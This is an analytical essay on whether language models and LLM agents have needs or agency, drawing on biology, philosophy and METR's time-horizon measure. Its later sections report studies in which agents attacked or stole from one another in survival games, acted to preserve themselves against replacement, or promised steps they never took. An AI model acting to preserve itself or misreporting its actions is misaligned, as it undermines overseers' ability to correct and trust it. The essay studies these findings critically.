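Engineers train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The training program slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, to reduce its error. Engineers usually then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, or on problems whose answers a program can check.

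People who ask whether "the model" has needs might mean the trained weights, a file that normally stays the same during use. They might mean a running conversation, in which each word the model produces becomes part of the text it responds to next. Or they might mean an agent, a model together with software that calls it repeatedly, stores memories for it, and gives it tools and sometimes a budget. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that the hardware is a poor candidate because it works the same way whatever the model is writing.

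| Condition | Trained weights | Running conversation | Agent with memory, tools and a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own boundary | No | No: the software decides where it ends | Slightly: it may rewrite the files that describe it |
| Falls apart if its activity stops | No | No: someone can save the text and resume later | No: it stops when the money runs out, but its files survive |
| Has norms that concern the whole system | No: developers decide what counts as an error | No: the user sets the task | Weakly: an empty budget stops everything, but only because the designers made that rule |
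| Values things according to its own state | No | Only according to a state that the text describes | Partly: it may value money more when its balance is low |
| Prepares for what is coming | No | It can plan, usually for the user's purposes | Yes, for example by spending less |

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) built six agents that come unusually close to meeting these conditions. At the start of each session, an agent reads files that describe who it is and how it should act, and it can rewrite them for the next session. This loop resembles self-production, but the agents don't produce the model that reads the files or the computers that run it. Masumori and colleagues don't claim that their agents are autopoietic. Every call to the model costs money, and an agent that spends its whole budget stops, but it can carry on as before when somebody pays.

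Developers retire models that perform badly, so a model's survival does depend on what it does, but only because the developers care about performance. If they stopped caring, a bad model would last as long as a good one. A dairy cow's need for water, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the farmer wants.

Anticipation is the easiest condition for an agent to meet. An agent might learn that a low balance leads to a shutdown and start writing shorter messages when its balance falls. This fits Sims's pattern of detecting one event and preparing for the next, but his rule also depends on vital needs, and the agent probably has none. Next-word prediction is a weaker candidate, because the model is no better or worse off whichever word comes next.

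### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros use a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient as their model of an agent, and set three conditions for agency. An agent must make and maintain itself as a distinct individual, get its norms from doing so, and be the source of what it does. Under the third condition, a nurse's movements are not the patient's actions, even though they serve the patient's needs.

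Barandiaran and Almendros think that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. It responds to prompts, but its output also feeds back into it, and agent software lets it give itself instructions. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and "a library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people wrote the training texts for their own purposes, and later training keeps the output within limits that people accept. They think such models transform human agency more than they exercise any of their own. They call what a person and a model do together "midtended", because the model comes closer to helping form the person's intentions than earlier tools did.

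They also argue that ChatGPT has no norms of its own because it doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone asks. This was a fair description of early chatbots, but, as they acknowledge, developers now often build self-checking into models. Their better argument is that the model has nothing to lose by missing a mistake.

Like Barandiaran's earlier work with Moreno, the paper allows for a second kind of identity, made of habits that sustain one another. The OpenLife agents seem to have developed something a little like this. Masumori and colleagues measured how much each agent's writing differed from the others'. In unprompted text, the difference was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level. In conversation, the agents continued to sound alike. Agents with separate memories therefore came to write about different things. However, a habit-based identity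 also requires that agents restore their habits after a disruption, and nobody tested whether they would.

### Is agency a kind of computation?

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can accept every entry in the table but deny that the entries matter. Barandiaran and Almendros describe this view but reject it. On this view, a person who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has drawn an inference, and a language model can draw the same one. The model has never seen rain, but the person also drew the inference without seeing any that morning. The philosopher Luciano Floridi also counts such systems as agents, because they can act without outside control, but he describes them as having "agency without intelligence".

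The functionalist reply works well for inference but is less convincing about preference, because a forecast of rain gives a reason to take an umbrella only to someone who minds getting wet or is helping someone who does.

In 2024 Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued that agency is not computation. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but an organism first has to work out which of countless features of its surroundings are relevant. An algorithm for finding what is relevant would itself need a well-defined problem, so the same difficulty would recur. Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms avoid this difficulty because they have to keep producing themselves, which makes some things matter to them. Language models pose a problem for this argument because they routinely turn vague requests into well-defined tasks. The best reply is probably that they learned what people find relevant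 from what people wrote.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, distinguish between a system that can be modelled as a computation and one that is a computation. An engineer can write an algorithm that describes a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, but the governor itself only follows its physical dynamics. They suggest that life and cognition may go beyond what algorithms can describe, though they accept that nobody has proved that any physical process does.

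This distinction also makes it harder to dismiss language models as "just computation". Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands say that physical computers aren't really computational either, because they are material things that people describe in mathematical terms. If so, we have to examine a computer's physical organisation to find out whether it has needs, just as we would with a cell.

A computationalist can also agree with the biogenic theorists. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, defines computation as the physical transformation of information by a system's own dynamics, so cells compute, but restricts cognition proper to living systems, arguing that materials that merely sense and adapt don't maintain themselves or have norms of their own.

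The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, go further. They hold that only cells can have minimal agency, and that a machine's apparent agency belongs to the people who made it. They were contributing to an exchange in the journal *Organisms*, in which Denis Noble and Ray Noble emphasised that organisms produce novelty. Soto and Sonnenschein rely on three features of organisms:

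- Organisms are precarious. They have to find food and avoid being eaten, and they make their own material.
- They have a history, because every organism comes from an earlier one.
- Their functions depend on the particular materials they consist of, whereas software can run on different hardware.

Precariousness is the best of these reasons. The appeal to history would exclude a fully synthetic cell even if it could starve. The argument from materials generalises from the only self-maintaining systems anyone has studied, so it is weak evidence about what other materials could do. Soto and Sonnenschein also ask who would judge whether an AI's action had succeeded, the AI or its creator. The creator or the user usually judges this for present language models, which supports their conclusion about these systems. Soto and Sonnenschein agree with the Nobles that governments should regulate AI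 whether or not it could ever have agency.

### Long tasks and long horizons

Language models seem to belong near the strong end of Sims's continuum, because they can write about absent things, combine concepts in new ways, plan, and carry out long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this last ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

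It is tempting to treat this as a measure of future-orientedness, which would put the models well ahead of yeast, with its three hours. But the 27 hours are human hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task, and then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the human time and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

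p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance of success and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 27 hours and, for illustration, a β of 1, the model would succeed at 75% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

The model's own working time doesn't appear in this formula. The result also depends on how accurately researchers have timed people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time was much more reliable.

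Future-orientedness concerns the interval between a cue and the event the organism is preparing for, which is different from how long a task takes. Adding up a very long column of figures could take a person a week without requiring any thought about the next one. A tree that forms buds in autumn is preparing for events months away, though it does nothing a person would call a long task. Language models can produce plans for events months away, but METR's figure doesn't measure this ability, and the plans are normally for someone else's future.

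### Concepts without needs

Sims treats weak intentionality as the basis from which strong intentionality developed. If strong intentionality can't exist without that basis, no system should be able to have concepts without vital needs. Language models seem to do so, which means that either concepts don't depend on needs, or the models' concepts derive from people's, or the models only appear to have concepts.

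Sims's own example of strong intentionality makes the first of these plausible. If someone in Edinburgh can use the concept of a black widow without any biological need for it, it isn't obvious why having the concept should require biological needs at all. Sims's evidence that the two are connected is mainly evolutionary, and evolution isn't always the only route to a result. Aeroplanes have wings, for example, but never had the forelimbs from which birds' wings evolved. A defender of Sims could reply that aeroplanes must still satisfy the same aerodynamics as birds, and that having needs might be a similar requirement for having concepts. To make this more than an analogy, the defender would have to find something that a system without needs can't do with a concept.

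Barandiaran and Almendros favour the view that a language model's content is borrowed. The words in a book about spiders refer to spiders only because people use them that way, which philosophers call derived intentionality. A language model gets its content from such texts, so they describe that content as derived at second hand. When the model reasons by writing out steps and then responding to them, they call the result a third order of derived intentionality. This borrowing explains how a system with no needs can write sensibly about hunger, and why what it writes reflects human concerns.

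But a person can have a concept they borrowed. The person in Edinburgh probably learned about black widows from books or other people. The important difference may be that this person also has content they didn't borrow, such as being thirsty or feeling a room get warmer, and can connect the borrowed concepts to it. A language model may have no such content. When a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, though, a program it writes with a serious error will fail, whatever people have written about it. The model's content is then partly answerable to something besides human text, although people still chose the problems and decided that failure should count against the model.

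One argument that language models only appear to have concepts is that engineers reward them for producing text like ours, so we would expect them to talk fluently about spiders or hunger even if they had no concept of either. This is a good reason not to accept what a model says about itself as evidence. But it doesn't explain why models succeed at long technical tasks, where plausible text isn't enough to succeed.

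Appearance alone is therefore the least convincing explanation. The other two are compatible. Language models may have concepts that they acquired from people, who developed theirs as living organisms with needs. Sims could then be right about the origin of concepts, even if a system can now have them without meeting his conditions for weak intentionality. Oddly, his account would then count a system at the strong end of the continuum as cognitive even if it had never prepared for anything that mattered to it, because he says that a behaviour's position on the continuum is irrelevant to whether it is cognitive.

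The two main criteria for cognition rank a bacterium and a language model in opposite orders. Adams requires concepts. *E. coli* fails this criterion because it can't distinguish warmth from molecular motion, but a language model can explain why a child might believe that a room is getting warmer without believing anything about molecules. The model meets the criterion if its states have meanings of their own, though Adams could still exclude it by insisting that borrowed meanings don't count. Lyon requires information processing that serves an organism's existential needs. *E. coli* meets this criterion. The language model doesn't, and improving its reasoning would raise its rank only by Adams's criterion.

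### A simulated struggle to survive

If language-model agents tried to stay in existence for their own sake, they might have the beginnings of weak intentionality. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested agents based on eight models in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 when it found food. Agents could also reproduce, share energy, or kill one another for it. At each step, the software gave the model a description of the agent's surroundings and condition and prompted it for its thoughts and next action. Agents weren't instructed to survive, but their instructions included the rule that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero.

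In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers repeated the test after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The table gives the percentage of trials with at least one attack or act of sharing for six of the models.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy, without the game sentence |
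|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials in each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

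In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told single agents to go north and collect treasure. Nearly all the models complied when the route was safe. When the agents had to cross poison that the instructions described as deadly, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. These three got fewer than seven steps north on average, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison probably stopped them. Turning back may therefore reflect good judgement about the task as much as a wish to live, because an agent that dies can't collect the treasure.

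Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's response to the game sentence may indicate a genuine survival instinct. People also worry less about dying when they know they are playing a game, but both conditions were simulations, and the model was never in danger. Both agents in a trial apparently ran on the same model, so the model lost nothing when either agent died. The "energy" was a number in the text the model received, similar to the robot input labelled "thirst" that Froese and Ziemke discussed.

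A learned pattern explains the results better than a need does. Human writing is full of people and animals struggling to survive, so a model trained on it will tend to continue a story about scarcity in the same way. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human text, though they leave open whether it amounts to "genuine goal formation". The differences between models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku usually giving its energy away, also fit this explanation, because developers train their models to play different sorts of character.

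### Later tests

Several groups have since made survival more prominent. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) have limited lifespans as well as limited energy, and the software tells them how much of each remains. Some of them stole energy from one another and then kept written records of the thefts. In *The Energy Society* (2026), by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, agents pay for every piece of text they generate. The cost is

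C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, and S is the size of the model in billions of weights. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 30 units and a model of size 9 45 units. Agents earn energy by answering questions correctly.

This energy loss is less arbitrary than the energy lost by moving around an imaginary grid, because it depends on how much computing the model does. But Hansen and colleagues told the agents to stay active, and say they use "survival" only as an analogy. When they changed the goal from maximising an agent's own energy to maximising the group's, some agents gave away so much that they shut down. Organisms also sacrifice themselves for others, but a bacterium's need for food doesn't depend on instructions that someone else can change.

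Other researchers test whether models resist being shut down or replaced. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same performance figures in two roles, as the system in use and as its proposed replacement. A model shows bias if it recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system but recommends replacing it when it plays the replacement. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person left the agent to handle a decision about itself. The agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some promised to take a step and never took it. The rate of self-preservation also depended strongly on the type of decision and the pressures in the scenario.

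A need is hard to infer from self-preserving behaviour in AI agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and concludes that role-playing and following instructions remain possible explanations. In one of those studies, the model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the combination of a goal, an environment and the available actions. An agent with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it would otherwise care, whereas finding sugar matters to a bacterium because it has to stay alive.

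The OpenLife agents had the best opportunity to support themselves, but they did it badly. Masumori and colleagues gave them a starting balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. The researchers then provided $15 a day. After about twelve weeks, the only income any agent had earned on its own initiative was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that competently solves problems it is given is "markedly weaker" at finding and solving problems that would help it persist.

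The agents did become much more active on their own initiative, but this followed changes to their instructions. The researchers removed a rule against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new description from anything that emerged by itself. The agents' lack of money was also partly due to their environment, just as *E. coli* would starve in a dish without food. Many websites require a phone number or try to keep automated users out.
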